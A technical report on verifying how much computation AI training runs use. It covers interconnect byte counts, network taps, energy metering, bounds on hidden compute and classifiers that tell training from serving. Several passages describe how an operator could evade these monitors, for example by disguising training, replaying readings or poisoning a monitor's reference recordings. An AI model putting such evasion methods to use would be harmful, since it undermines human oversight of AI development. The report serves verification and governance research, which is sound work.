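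How much these methods lower a byte count depends on where the counter is. Suppose the reference run used eight learners of 32 copies each and synchronised them every 100 steps. Traffic between learners would fall by a factor of 100. But the 32 copies inside each learner would still average their gradients at every step, so each chip would send 15.1 GB of gradients instead of 15.6 GB, and its tensor and pipeline traffic would not change. Even if every copy were its own learner, a chip's total would drop by about a tenth.

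Covenant-72B shows the same contrast. Each participant sharded the model across its own chips. If the software fetched the weights once per pass, eight chips would have sent each other about 90 TB in the 30 steps between exchanges, while only 2 GB left the site.

### The bandwidth limit in US export rules

The US government has already tried to regulate AI chips by the speed of their links. Under the export rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for sale to China if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could transfer at least 600 GB/s in total to and from other chips. The A100, with 600 GB/s over NVLink, met both conditions.

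NVIDIA responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 whose NVLink ran at 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, which matched the H100's speed in the number formats used for AI training but had 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth instead of 900. Both chips were legal to sell in China. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the bandwidth condition, kept total processing performance and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. The new rule covered the A800 and H800.

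By a rough estimate, the H800's slower links would have slowed the reference run only a little. Sending 143 GB takes 0.32 seconds at the H100's 450 GB/s in each direction and 0.72 seconds at the H800's 200 GB/s. The extra 0.4 seconds would make each 3.7-second step about 11% longer if none of the transfer overlapped with computation. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeek-V3 on H800s, using about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND rule.

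The rule limited how fast a chip could send data, not how much it sent, so it isn't an exact precedent for a byte counter. But NVIDIA could change the regulated quantity by selling a different chip, while leaving the arithmetic almost unchanged. A threshold on bytes would be even easier to get around, because a developer can change the batch size or the gradient format in software. Bytes sent would therefore be a poor basis for a threshold, even if every counter were secure.

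### Counting at the chip or on the network

No single point carries all the traffic. On an H100 server, data for other servers bypasses NVLink and goes over PCIe to a network adapter, then through switches.

| Where the counter is | Reference run, per chip per step | What it misses or mixes up |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, on the chip | 143 GB | Misses traffic between servers |
| PCIe, on the chip | 16 GB | Mixes network traffic with transfers to the host's memory |
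| Network between servers | 16 GB | Misses traffic inside a server |
| Edge of the data centre | Almost nothing, if the run uses one site | Misses everything inside |

On PCIe, network traffic can be mixed with a larger volume of other data. If the operator kept the optimiser's data in the host's memory, as in the previous section, moving it would add 47 GB per step, about three times the 16 GB of network traffic. The counters on the chip cover the most traffic, but the owner controls the path used to read them.

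A verifier can instead attach its own devices, called network taps, to the cables. Baker and colleagues treat taps as a separate layer of verification that could work with existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the whole facility, and taps on the internal network 0.2% to 1.5%.

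A tap misses any traffic that stays below its level of the network. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish without crossing a tap placed between pods. Copper links are also harder to tap than fibre. An optical splitter can divert some of the light from a fibre without interrupting it, but tapping copper needs active electronics and probably the manufacturer's help. NVIDIA's newer racks connect 72 chips by copper, which makes more of the traffic hard to tap.

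Internal traffic is also too heavy to record in full. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 chips could exchange 204.8 Tbit/s with other units, and suggests putting a splitter on every link but recording only one randomly chosen link at a time. Counting bytes wouldn't require recording the contents. Network switches can count the bytes on every port, but the operator usually runs the switches too.

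*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of the data centre that would hash all data entering or leaving and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator would keep the data, and the verifier could later demand that a secure facility check any part of it against the declared work. With 3,200 random checks, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand. The gateway would also rewrite packet headers and even out packet timing, so that neither could carry hidden messages. Optical splitters would let the operator and the verifier watch each other's equipment, so they would not need a processor that both trust.

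The gateway wouldn't measure the size of a training run, because it doesn't monitor traffic between chips. It is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving, but an operator could still hide data in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 Mbit/s this way in the worst case. At that rate, leaking the reference model's 1 TB of 16-bit weights would take a little over two days. They expect that making the model's calculations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

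### What serving systems send

Serving a large model also takes many chips that exchange data constantly. Tensor parallelism needs two exchanges per layer for the 2N operations of a forward pass, and four for the 6N operations of training. Serving therefore sends 1.5 times as many bytes per operation as training. If the reference cluster spent 89 days serving the model at 5% utilisation, with one copy per server, each chip would send about 56 PB over NVLink, more than the 32 PB of gradients in the training run.

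Serving traffic often crosses the network as well. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek used groups of four servers to read prompts and groups of 18 to generate the answers. Each prompt-reading group must send its cache of earlier tokens to a group that generates answers. At 256 KB per token, the figure given earlier for Qwen3-32B, the cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens is 26 GB.

Much less data leaves the building. Cankaya estimates from DeepSeek's published speeds that a unit of 256 chips sends its customers about 0.77 Gbit/s, most of it the formatting around each token. That is close to the 0.84 Gbit/s that Decoupled DiLoCo needed in the eight-site simulation, so the volume of outgoing data can't distinguish a site that serves customers from one that takes part in a distributed training run.

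A byte count is more useful for showing that chips did not work together. If 128 H100s exchanged nothing with any other chips for 89 days, they could have contributed at most 2 × 10^24 operations to any one model, even at their FP8 peak. The verifier can then assess each isolated group instead of adding up the operations of every chip in the building. But the permitted traffic would have to be very small. With Covenant-72B's compression and schedule, a 128-chip copy of the reference model would upload only about 1 Gbit/s, while the same number of chips serving customers might send 0.4 Gbit/s. For groups that need to communicate that much, the verifier would have to check what they send as well as how much.

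## Energy drawn by the chip

Every operation uses some energy, and an electricity meter outside the chip can measure that energy without relying on the operator's hardware or software, which no counter inside the chip can do. Converting joules into a number of operations is difficult because the energy used per operation varies a lot.

### Why every operation costs energy

A chip's circuits hold electric charge. Whenever a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back, charge flows in or out, and the energy ends up as heat. Multiplying two numbers changes many bits. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, model a chip's power draw as

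P = rF + P0

where P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy per operation in joules. P0 is the overhead, which the chip draws even when it computes nothing. It includes leakage through the transistors, cooling and input/output.

Engineers measure the energy per operation in picojoules (1 pJ is 10^-12 J). It depends on the number of bits that change, the amount of circuitry each operation involves and the square of the supply voltage. Clock speed has no direct effect, since doubling it doubles both the operations per second and the power they need. But a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation.

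Dividing the power by the operation rate gives the average energy per operation:

P ÷ F = r + P0 ÷ F

A chip that spends more time waiting therefore uses more energy per operation, even if the arithmetic itself costs the same.

### The reference run in gigawatt-hours

The H100's rated maximum power is 700 W. If every chip in the reference run drew that much throughout, the total would be

700 W × (2.53 × 10^11 chip-seconds) ≈ 1.77 × 10^14 J ≈ 49 GWh

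or 1.77 pJ per model operation. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), a method for estimating the energy used in serving, assumes 0.52 pJ for each 16-bit tensor-core operation on an H100 and 11.68 pJ for each bit moved to or from memory. At those rates, arithmetic accounts for about 14 GWh of the 49. Memory traffic adds another 9 GWh if the chips perform 300 operations per byte. More than half of the energy goes to overhead and to other parts of the chip.

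A verifier who knows only that the chips used 49 GWh has to assume an energy per operation to convert that figure into a number of operations. Kimpson and colleagues measured the table's values of 1.10 and 2.19 pJ on the older A100.

| Assumed energy per operation | Operations implied by 49 GWh |
|---|---|
| 0.52 pJ (arithmetic alone, H100) | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 1.10 pJ (cheapest 16-bit multiplication, A100) | 1.6 × 10^26 |
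| 1.77 pJ (true average of the reference run) | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2.19 pJ (most expensive 16-bit multiplication, A100) | 0.8 × 10^26 |

A strict upper limit has to assume the lowest energy per operation, which gives 3.4 × 10^26 operations. Timing the chips gave a tighter limit of 2.5 × 10^26 in BF16, so an energy meter doesn't improve the upper limit for a busy cluster.

A low energy reading is more informative than a high one. If an H100 needs at least 0.52 pJ per BF16 operation, then 10^26 operations need at least 14 GWh, and a cluster of H100s that used only 10 GWh can't have performed them in that format. The minimum would probably be lower for FP8.

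A high energy reading doesn't show that the chips were training, because serving can draw almost as much power. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models. Its figures imply that each H100 drew about 650 W while training the 32-billion-parameter base model. During reinforcement learning, some chips generated text, which is the same work as serving, and drew an estimated 600 W each. If the reference cluster served customers for 89 days at 600 W per chip and 5% utilisation, it would use 42 GWh. A verifier who assumed 1.77 pJ per operation would infer 8.6 × 10^25 operations, more than six times the number the cluster performed.

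### How much work a power reading could miss

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work a verifier could miss if it knew the declared work and the energy used. Their measure, beta (β), is the largest number of hidden operations consistent with the energy reading, divided by the number the machine could perform in the same period at its peak rate in the declared number format. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work was done, both of which help the verifier.

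Two limits apply to the hidden work. The first is the energy budget. The verifier knows how many operations the operator declared, but not exactly what each one cost. To avoid accusing honest operators, it has to accept any total up to that of the most expensive honest run. If the declared work actually cost less, the difference could have powered something else:

hidden operations ≤ (cost range × declared operations + overhead range) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

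The per-operation range is the gap between the highest and lowest possible energy per declared operation, and the overhead range is the uncertainty in the overhead energy.

The machine's capacity sets a second limit on the hidden work. If the declared work uses a share h of that capacity, 1 − h is left. The A100 runs twice as fast in INT8 as in 16-bit formats, so the hidden work can be at most 2 × (1 − h) times the machine's 16-bit capacity.

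Beta is the smaller of the energy limit and the capacity limit. More declared work raises the energy limit, because it adds uncertainty that can conceal undeclared work. It also lowers the capacity limit, which reaches zero when declared work fully occupies the machine.

### The A100 measurements

To measure how much the energy per operation varies, the team multiplied matrices on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. It ranged from 0.786 pJ for zeros in INT8 to 19.5 pJ for an FP32 pattern designed to change as many bits as possible.

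| What changes | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from INT8 to FP32 | 13.5-fold |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88-fold |
| Data mostly in the cache or streamed from memory | 1.04-fold |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5-fold (estimated, not measured) |

The three measured effects multiply to 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold difference between the combinations that use the least and most energy, so the effects seem to be largely independent.

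Much of the format effect comes from FP32, which the A100 processes in its general units instead of its tensor cores. This gap seems to persist on the newer GB200. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested software on that chip that builds each 32-bit product from nine BF16 products on the tensor cores. For large matrices, the software did about 40% more useful work per joule than ordinary FP32, even though it required nine times as many multiplications. Each BF16 multiplication must therefore have used about a thirteenth of the energy of an FP32 multiplication.

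Data location mattered little because large multiplications reuse each byte many times. Kimpson and colleagues expect it to matter much more for memory-bound work.

The idle chip drew from 62.9 W when cold to 96.2 W just after heavy work. Allowing for 5% meter error at each end widens the range of possible overhead to 41 W.

The team also measured how much the total energy rose when the chip did extra work. Each extra INT8 operation took 0.53 pJ, and each extra FP16 operation took 0.77 pJ. These figures are lower than the averages above because the chip uses most of its overhead energy whether or not it does the extra work. For a cautious bound, the team used 0.51 pJ, the lower confidence limit for INT8.

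### Beta is 1.16 in the worst case

The main result assumes that the verifier has confirmed the declared work ran in FP16. This narrows the cost range to 1.10–2.19 pJ. The overhead range adds 0.26 to the energy limit. The worst case comes when the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity:

energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

capacity limit: 2 × (1 − 0.42) ≈ 1.16

A power trace can't rule out hidden work 16% larger than the most the machine could have done in the declared format. This is possible only because INT8 is faster than FP16. The worst case isn't unusual, since the reference run's utilisation is 40%.

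Beta may overstate the danger, since it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time. To find out how much work could actually be hidden, the team constructed schedules and ran them on another A100. The most successful schedule hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity and still passed the energy test. The declared work in that run used 21.6% of capacity, and at that level the formula allows up to 0.72 to be hidden. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

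If the A100 result held for the reference cluster, even the lower figure would amount to 41% of the cluster's BF16 ceiling of 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which is enough for a second reference run.

### What brings beta down

More information narrows the ranges in the formula. Each row of the table adds to the information in the rows above it, and the last column applies the A100 fractions to the reference cluster as a rough illustration.

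| What the verifier adds | Beta | Hidden operations on the reference cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms the declared number format | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Observes the clock speed and data location | Not estimated | – |
| Re-runs the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Assumes the hidden work resembles a real language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Rules out the overhead of a cold chip | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

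The verifier can re-run the declared work to measure how much energy it uses. That leaves the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's, which Kimpson and colleagues assume is 0.05 pJ per operation. This seems reasonable for chips of the same model, since measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2–3%. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, which might apply to chips from different makers, beta would be 0.54.

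This step depends on the one before it, because a verifier that doesn't know the operator's clock speed doesn't know the voltage either. Voltage alone can change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Without the clock speed, re-running the work would leave beta at about 1. According to the study, no secure method of observing the clock is deployable yet. An antenna beside the rack might eventually pick it up.

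**Restricting the hidden work** brings the largest proportional fall in the number of operations that could be hidden. The 0.51 pJ figure is for multiplying zeros, which trains nothing, so the team measured part of Pythia-6.9B, a small open language model, running in INT8 on real text. Each additional operation used at least 2.53 pJ, so the same spare energy would power only a fifth as many. This estimate assumes that the operator wants to hide similar work, and it is based on two configurations of a single layer. A more efficient implementation might use less energy.

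The verifier could instead assume that hidden training would need FP16. Beta would then be 0.66 if the verifier confirmed only the declared format, and 0.23 if it also re-ran the declared work.

Ruling out a cold chip narrows the overhead range from 41 W to 31 W, because a working chip can't have the idle draw of one that hasn't started. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining beta of 0.059. If the verifier could measure overhead directly, beta would fall to 0.030.

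At 0.059, a hidden run on the reference cluster could still exceed the European threshold, though it would be well below the American one. At 0.030, the hidden run would be about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, which is below both.

These numbers come from a single chip model, and the team couldn't hold the clock speed constant. A real operator could vary it, which would raise beta. No one has yet worked out the bound for a whole data centre, where the operator can choose how to spread declared work over thousands of chips. But the study uses only total energy, and measuring how power changes over time might narrow the range further and give clues about the type of work.

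### How accurate the chip's own readings are

NVIDIA's data-centre chips report both power averaged over a second and a running total of energy in millijoules, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). The running total is the natural choice for a meter. Each chip in the reference run uses about 5.4 × 10^9 J, which takes 43 bits to count in millijoules, so a 64-bit counter would never overflow in practice.

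*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) is the most thorough test of the power readings. The researchers examined more than 70 NVIDIA chips and compared those they had physical access to with an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation gave the error as 5 W, but they found that it was usually up to 5% of the reading, which is 35 W on an H100 at full power. The error comes mainly from small variations in the resistors that the sensor uses to measure current.

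Timing adds a second error. The A100 and H100 update their power reading every 100 ms, but the instantaneous reading covers only 25 ms of that time. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU, the instantaneous reading covers 20 ms of GPU activity and also includes the CPU's power, although its name doesn't suggest this.

These gaps matter a lot for short programs. When Yang and colleagues ran nine benchmarks once each and used the readings uncorrected, the energy figures were off by 39% on average and up to 70%. Repeating the programs, varying their timing and correcting for delays reduced the average error to about 5%. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source external sensor, notes that researchers have had to lengthen their programs by several orders of magnitude to get enough samples.

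An 89-day training run provides plenty of samples, so most of the timing error should average out. The 5% resistor error is constant for each chip but varies between chips. Across 32,768 chips, these errors should largely cancel unless they share a bias, though Yang and colleagues caution that this isn't guaranteed.

There is less evidence about the running total of energy. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training efficiency, treats the total as exact for its purposes and reports that workstation and consumer cards lack it. But Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy figure for it on the A100, and no documentation of whether it has the same sampling gaps. A designer should test it against an external meter before relying on it.

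### On-chip counter or external meter

An external meter can be far more accurate. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated meter on a server with four H100s. The meter's error was at most 0.07% plus 0.04% of the measuring range. It needed a separate channel for each of the server's four power supplies.

The larger advantage of metering energy is that the operator can't falsify the reading of a sealed meter on the power supply, as it could with an on-chip counter. The verifier still has to make sure that no power reaches the chips by another route. Even then, the operator can raise the reading by wasting electricity, and it decides what work the chips do with the energy.

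An external meter also measures more than the chips. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), a study of serving on two NVIDIA cards, notes that a server-level reading includes processors, memory, fans, storage, and losses in the power supplies and voltage regulators. The total therefore depends heavily on where the verifier puts the meter.

| Where the meter is | Reference run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
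| On the chips | 49 GWh | 700 W per chip |
| On the servers | About 67 GWh | 7.7 kW for each server of eight H100s |
| On the whole data centre | About 103 GWh | 2.088 times the chips' energy |

The server figure is based on *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which analysed measurements from H100 servers during training. The highest average power draw was 7.79 kW, 76% of the server's 10.2 kW rating, and an idle server drew 1.8 kW. The data-centre multiplier, which Morrison and colleagues used for Olmo 3, combines an estimate for servers and other computing equipment with the facility's own figure for cooling and power distribution.

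Newkirk and colleagues predicted a server's power from its workload with an average error of 11.4%, compared with 27–37% when they used the server's rating. A verifier may not be able to work backwards from power to operations as accurately, because in their model power levels off as the workload grows, so very different workloads can draw almost the same power. They also measured the workload in operations per training step, not per second, so the model can't give a running total.

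For an owner under inspection, the best option is probably a sealed meter on each server, supplemented by the on-chip counters, which are more detailed but less trusted. A cloud company that the verifier trusts can use the on-chip counters alone, so it doesn't have to subtract the energy used by fans and processors.

### Energy per operation in real runs

If real training runs all used about the same energy per operation, a verifier could convert energy to operations with a single factor. Few developers publish both the energy and the operations used in a run, but *Apertus* (2025) reports both for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a fully open Swiss language model. Training took 6.74 × 10^24 operations and about 5 GWh, or 2.7 pJ per operation.

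The 5 GWh is the developers' estimate, not a meter reading. They assumed that each module, which contains a GPU and a CPU, drew 560 W, and that 4,096 modules ran for about 90 days, including overheads. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, which at the same power is 3.4 GWh, or 1.8 pJ per operation. Including overheads therefore raises the energy per operation for the same model by about half.

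| Run | Basis of the energy figure | Energy per model operation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run (invented) | 700 W assumed | 1.8 pJ |
| Apertus 70B, main run only | 560 W assumed | 1.8 pJ |
| Apertus 70B, with overheads | 560 W assumed | 2.7 pJ |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, one stage | 560 W assumed | 2.1 pJ |
| OLMo 2 7B | Power logged during training | At least 2.0 pJ |
| OLMo 2 13B | Power logged during training | At least 2.1 pJ |
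| Llama 3.1 8B | Full rated power assumed | About 5 pJ |

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports a training speed of 5,474 tokens per second per chip for the first multimodal stage. The Apertus 1.5 figure is this report's calculation from that speed, using the 6ND rule and the earlier assumption of 560 W.

The two OLMo 2 rows are the only ones based on measured power. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives 131 MWh for the 7-billion-parameter model and 257 MWh for the 13-billion-parameter one. The table's values for energy per operation in these rows are minimums, since fewer training tokens would mean more energy per operation, and the values assume 5.6 trillion tokens. That is the most that *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), an account of the same group's energy use, reports for any model.

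Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* quotes Meta's energy figure of 1,022 MWh. Morrison and colleagues point out that Meta assumed its chips drew full power throughout. The figure is therefore effectively a count of chip-hours, and the high energy per operation mostly reflects low utilisation of about 14%. Every row with an assumed power has the same problem.

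Power also varies between stages of training. The Olmo 3 data work out at about 650 W per chip for the 32-billion-parameter base model and 380 to 490 W for its later training. During reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the weights drew 130 to 220 W because they spent about three quarters of the time waiting for the other chips to generate text.

Across these runs, the energy per operation ranges from 1.8 to about 5 pJ, even though none of the developers had a reason to manipulate it. The 49 GWh of the reference run could therefore correspond to anywhere from 3.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 operations. This estimate is accurate enough to expose a large mismatch with a count of operations, but not to determine whether a run crossed the American threshold.

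## Telling training from serving and other work

A count of operations shows how much a chip did, but not what the work was for. If the 32,768 chips of the reference run only served customers, at 5% utilisation, they would pass 10^25 operations in about ten weeks and 10^26 in just under two years. To find out whether the operations trained a model, a verifier needs either a second signal that differs between training and serving, or a declaration from the operator that the verifier can check.

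A single ratio of operations to bytes moved is not enough to tell training from other work. It can help as a second signal because generating text moves many bytes per operation. But when Rahman and Tajdari tested it on an H100 NVL with 286 set-ups that did no training, about 35% fell within training's range, including many that read prompts or classified images. The more successful tests look at how readings change over time.

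### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari's main experiment used nine readings that recent NVIDIA chips already report: how busy the processor and the memory are, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were serving and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

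They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. It correctly labelled 98.2% of windows as training or not training. It missed 1.1% of the windows that contained training and wrongly labelled 3.1% of the others as training. When the team left one GPU model out of the examples the classifier learned from and tested it on that model, accuracy was above 99%.

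The classifier works in two stages. The first separates AI from other work, mostly by levels, such as how much memory and power the chip uses. For the second, which separates training from serving, the team removed the levels and kept only patterns over time, such as how regularly power rises and falls. This makes sense because serving can fill the memory and draw almost as much power as training, but it doesn't repeat the same step every few seconds as training does.

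The most useful features for detecting disguised training were cumulative energy, how power and memory use vary together, and how memory use settles after a job starts. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as operators learn to imitate the other signals, because training takes about three times as much computation per token as serving. But the meter doesn't count tokens, and a chip that serves three times as many tokens as another chip trains on performs about as many operations.

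The team invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. They also tested each family on a classifier that had not been trained on it, to simulate an operator who invents a new disguise.

| Disguised training | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Families included in the classifier's examples | 100% |
| Unseen, on one chip | 94% on average |
| Unseen, on several chips | At least 99.6% |
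| Unseen, designed with knowledge of the classifier | 43–87% |

The last row may be optimistic, because the classifier had already been retrained on other disguises of the same kind. Before the retraining, the most successful of these disguises escaped detection 94% of the time. A verifier should therefore keep its classifier secret, and assume that if the classifier leaks, detection will be poor for a while.

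The results for several chips are the most relevant to large runs. Rahman and Tajdari credit them partly to patterns in NVLink traffic. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have picked up these patterns indirectly, for example through power. A meter that counted NVLink traffic directly might do better.

All of these rates depend on the readings being authentic. It is reasonable to assume this of a tenant, but an owner could replay a recording of permitted work, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold for an owner only if the hardware protects the read path.

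They also compared the power readings from a desktop computer with those of a plug-in meter at the wall. The two agreed fairly well on ordinary work, with a correlation of 0.9. Some disguises put much more load on the host computer, raising the power used outside the GPU from 68–80 W to 180–230 W. The chip's own readings did not include this extra power.

### Listening to the power cable

A sensor on the power cable avoids the problem of forged readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. They sampled the current 10 million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings, which covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling.

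Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Its features don't depend on the absolute size of the signal, so the probe can identify the type of work but can't replace a count of operations. The probe could also sample more slowly, because accuracy barely changed when the team kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 a second.

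The weight update at the end of each step gave training away most clearly. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory bandwidth to limit the update, which makes the current quieter than during the forward and backward passes. In the reference run, each chip has to read and write about 28 bytes for each of its 3.9 billion parameters:

28 × (3.9 × 10^9) ÷ (3.35 × 10^12 bytes/s) ≈ 0.033 seconds

The optimiser's update takes about 1% of a 3.7-second step. A fast probe could easily detect it, but one that takes a reading every second would usually miss it. If the developer shards the optimiser's data among all 256 copies to save memory, the update takes only about 0.13 milliseconds per chip. Exchanging gradients would probably still leave a visible pause, though nobody seems to have tested this on a run of that size.

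Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training under four disguises and tested the classifier on each one after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the remaining one. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power during a weight update raised the lower figure to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, the 89-day reference run would take between four and ten months, unless the operator used proportionally more chips.

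They compare their results with a figure of 98.2% for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on unseen disguises, but that is its accuracy on the whole collection. The comparable figure is 92.2%. The two studies also used different disguises, so their rates can't be used to tell which sensor is better.

### Comparing the signal with declared work

Both classifiers need examples of training, and their designers have to anticipate how an operator might hide it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a model to recognize permitted work. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the current while the chip does it. The model learns from these recordings and raises an alarm when the current doesn't match them.

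Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. A model scores how unusual each five-second window is and flags those above a threshold, which is set using a separate set of recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five disguises, although it had no examples of training or of the disguises.

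Kimpson then ran the model as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when the model flagged three of five consecutive windows. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among serving, the shortest of which lasted five seconds. The median detection delay was three seconds. In 8.8 hours of permitted work, the monitor raised one false alarm.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. Serving caused no false alarms in that half-hour, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The serving was also very uniform. A real service runs several models under changing demand, and the verifier would have to record every kind of work that the operator is allowed to do. Recordings from one day aren't enough. A model based on a few minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other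 days.

Faulty reference recordings can make the monitor fail in two ways. If the verifier leaves a type of permitted work out of every recording, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly while the chip does that work, so somebody will notice. The monitor can also fail without raising an alarm. In one test, idle time was missing from the recordings that the model learned from but present in those that set the threshold. The model scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training, and the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 hidden episodes.

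An operator could deliberately make the monitor fail silently by training while the verifier makes the recordings. When training made up about 5% of the windows that set the threshold, detection of one hidden run fell to zero. The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip, but ordinary training isn't a sufficient test, because the corrupted monitor still flagged more than 99% of it while missing the hidden run. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with work that closely resembles what an operator might hide.

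An alarm here shows only that the work was undeclared. Undeclared scientific computing would set it off as reliably as undeclared training, so an inspector would have to find out which it was. A cloud company with thousands of customers couldn't use this method, because it doesn't know in advance what they will run. The method is better suited to a data centre that an agreement limits to a short list of activities.

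Kimpson's recordings also showed how poorly a classifier may transfer to another laboratory's measurements. Kimpson applied both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to the new recordings, which came from the same model of chip. The version trained on examples of disguises labelled all prompt-reading as training. The version trained without them made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Differences in sampling rate and filtering between the studies may explain part of this, and a regulator would face similar differences between data centres.

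### From one chip to a cluster

These experiments were tiny by the standards of frontier training.

| Study | Most chips in one run | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 8 | 70 billion parameters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 | 21 billion |
| Kimpson | 1 | 168 million |
| Reference run (invented) | 32,768 | 500 billion |

False alarms increase in proportion to the number of chips, so at Kimpson's rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours, the reference cluster would produce about 3,700 an hour. Inspectors could not investigate each one, so the verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before raising an alarm. This should work well for ordinary large runs, because thousands of chips go through the same step at the same time, while false alarms on separate chips are probably more scattered in time.

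The step may even be visible in the power drawn by the whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the team that calculated how much work a power reading could miss, notes that operators of data centres and electricity grids already have to manage the swings in power that training causes. The team simulated a data centre that trains and serves at once, and concluded that a meter outside the operator's control could detect synchronous training, in which all the chips keep in step, and that hiding it would be expensive.

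That result is encouraging for large runs, but it comes from a simulation, and such runs don't have to be fully synchronous. Decoupled DiLoCo, for example, lets groups of chips train at different speeds, which would probably make their common rhythm less distinct. A test on a real cluster of a few thousand chips, running both training and a busy service for customers, would be much more informative than another single-chip study.

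### Reinforcement learning

None of the three experiments on real chips included reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the answers is physically the same work as serving, so no sensor on the chips doing it would show that it is part of training.

Public figures for a developer's total compute don't necessarily show how large this part is. According to backslashN, Anthropic's 10^26 figure for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, but it is a single total. We can still estimate the split within reinforcement learning, because generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. If the developer trains once on every answer, generation accounts for 2 of every 8 operations, and its share is higher if the developer discards some answers.

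Generation takes a much larger share of the chip-hours because it uses the chips less efficiently. The table is based on assumed utilisation of 5% for generation and 40% for training, as in the earlier examples, and leaves out the computation needed for scoring.

| Share of generated tokens used for training | Generation's share of operations | Generation's share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 73% |
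| Half | 40% | 84% |
| A quarter | 57% | 91% |

The long waits of Olmo 3's training chips during reinforcement learning suggest that this is realistic.

Whether a meter counts the tokens generated during reinforcement learning can determine whether a training run exceeds a legal threshold. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on initial training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, and trains on half of the tokens it generates. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the American threshold. If the verifier excludes everything that looks like serving, it misses the 2 × 10^25 operations spent generating tokens, and the total drops to 9 × 10^25, below the threshold. Counting all serving would include those operations, but ordinary customer traffic would then put every large service over the threshold.

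Some work can be both serving and training. A company can answer a customer's question and later train on the conversation, so the purpose of the operations may not be settled until weeks after the chip performed them, and no sensor could detect it at the time. A regulator would also have to decide whether generating such text counts towards the training total, just as it would have to decide for synthetic training data.

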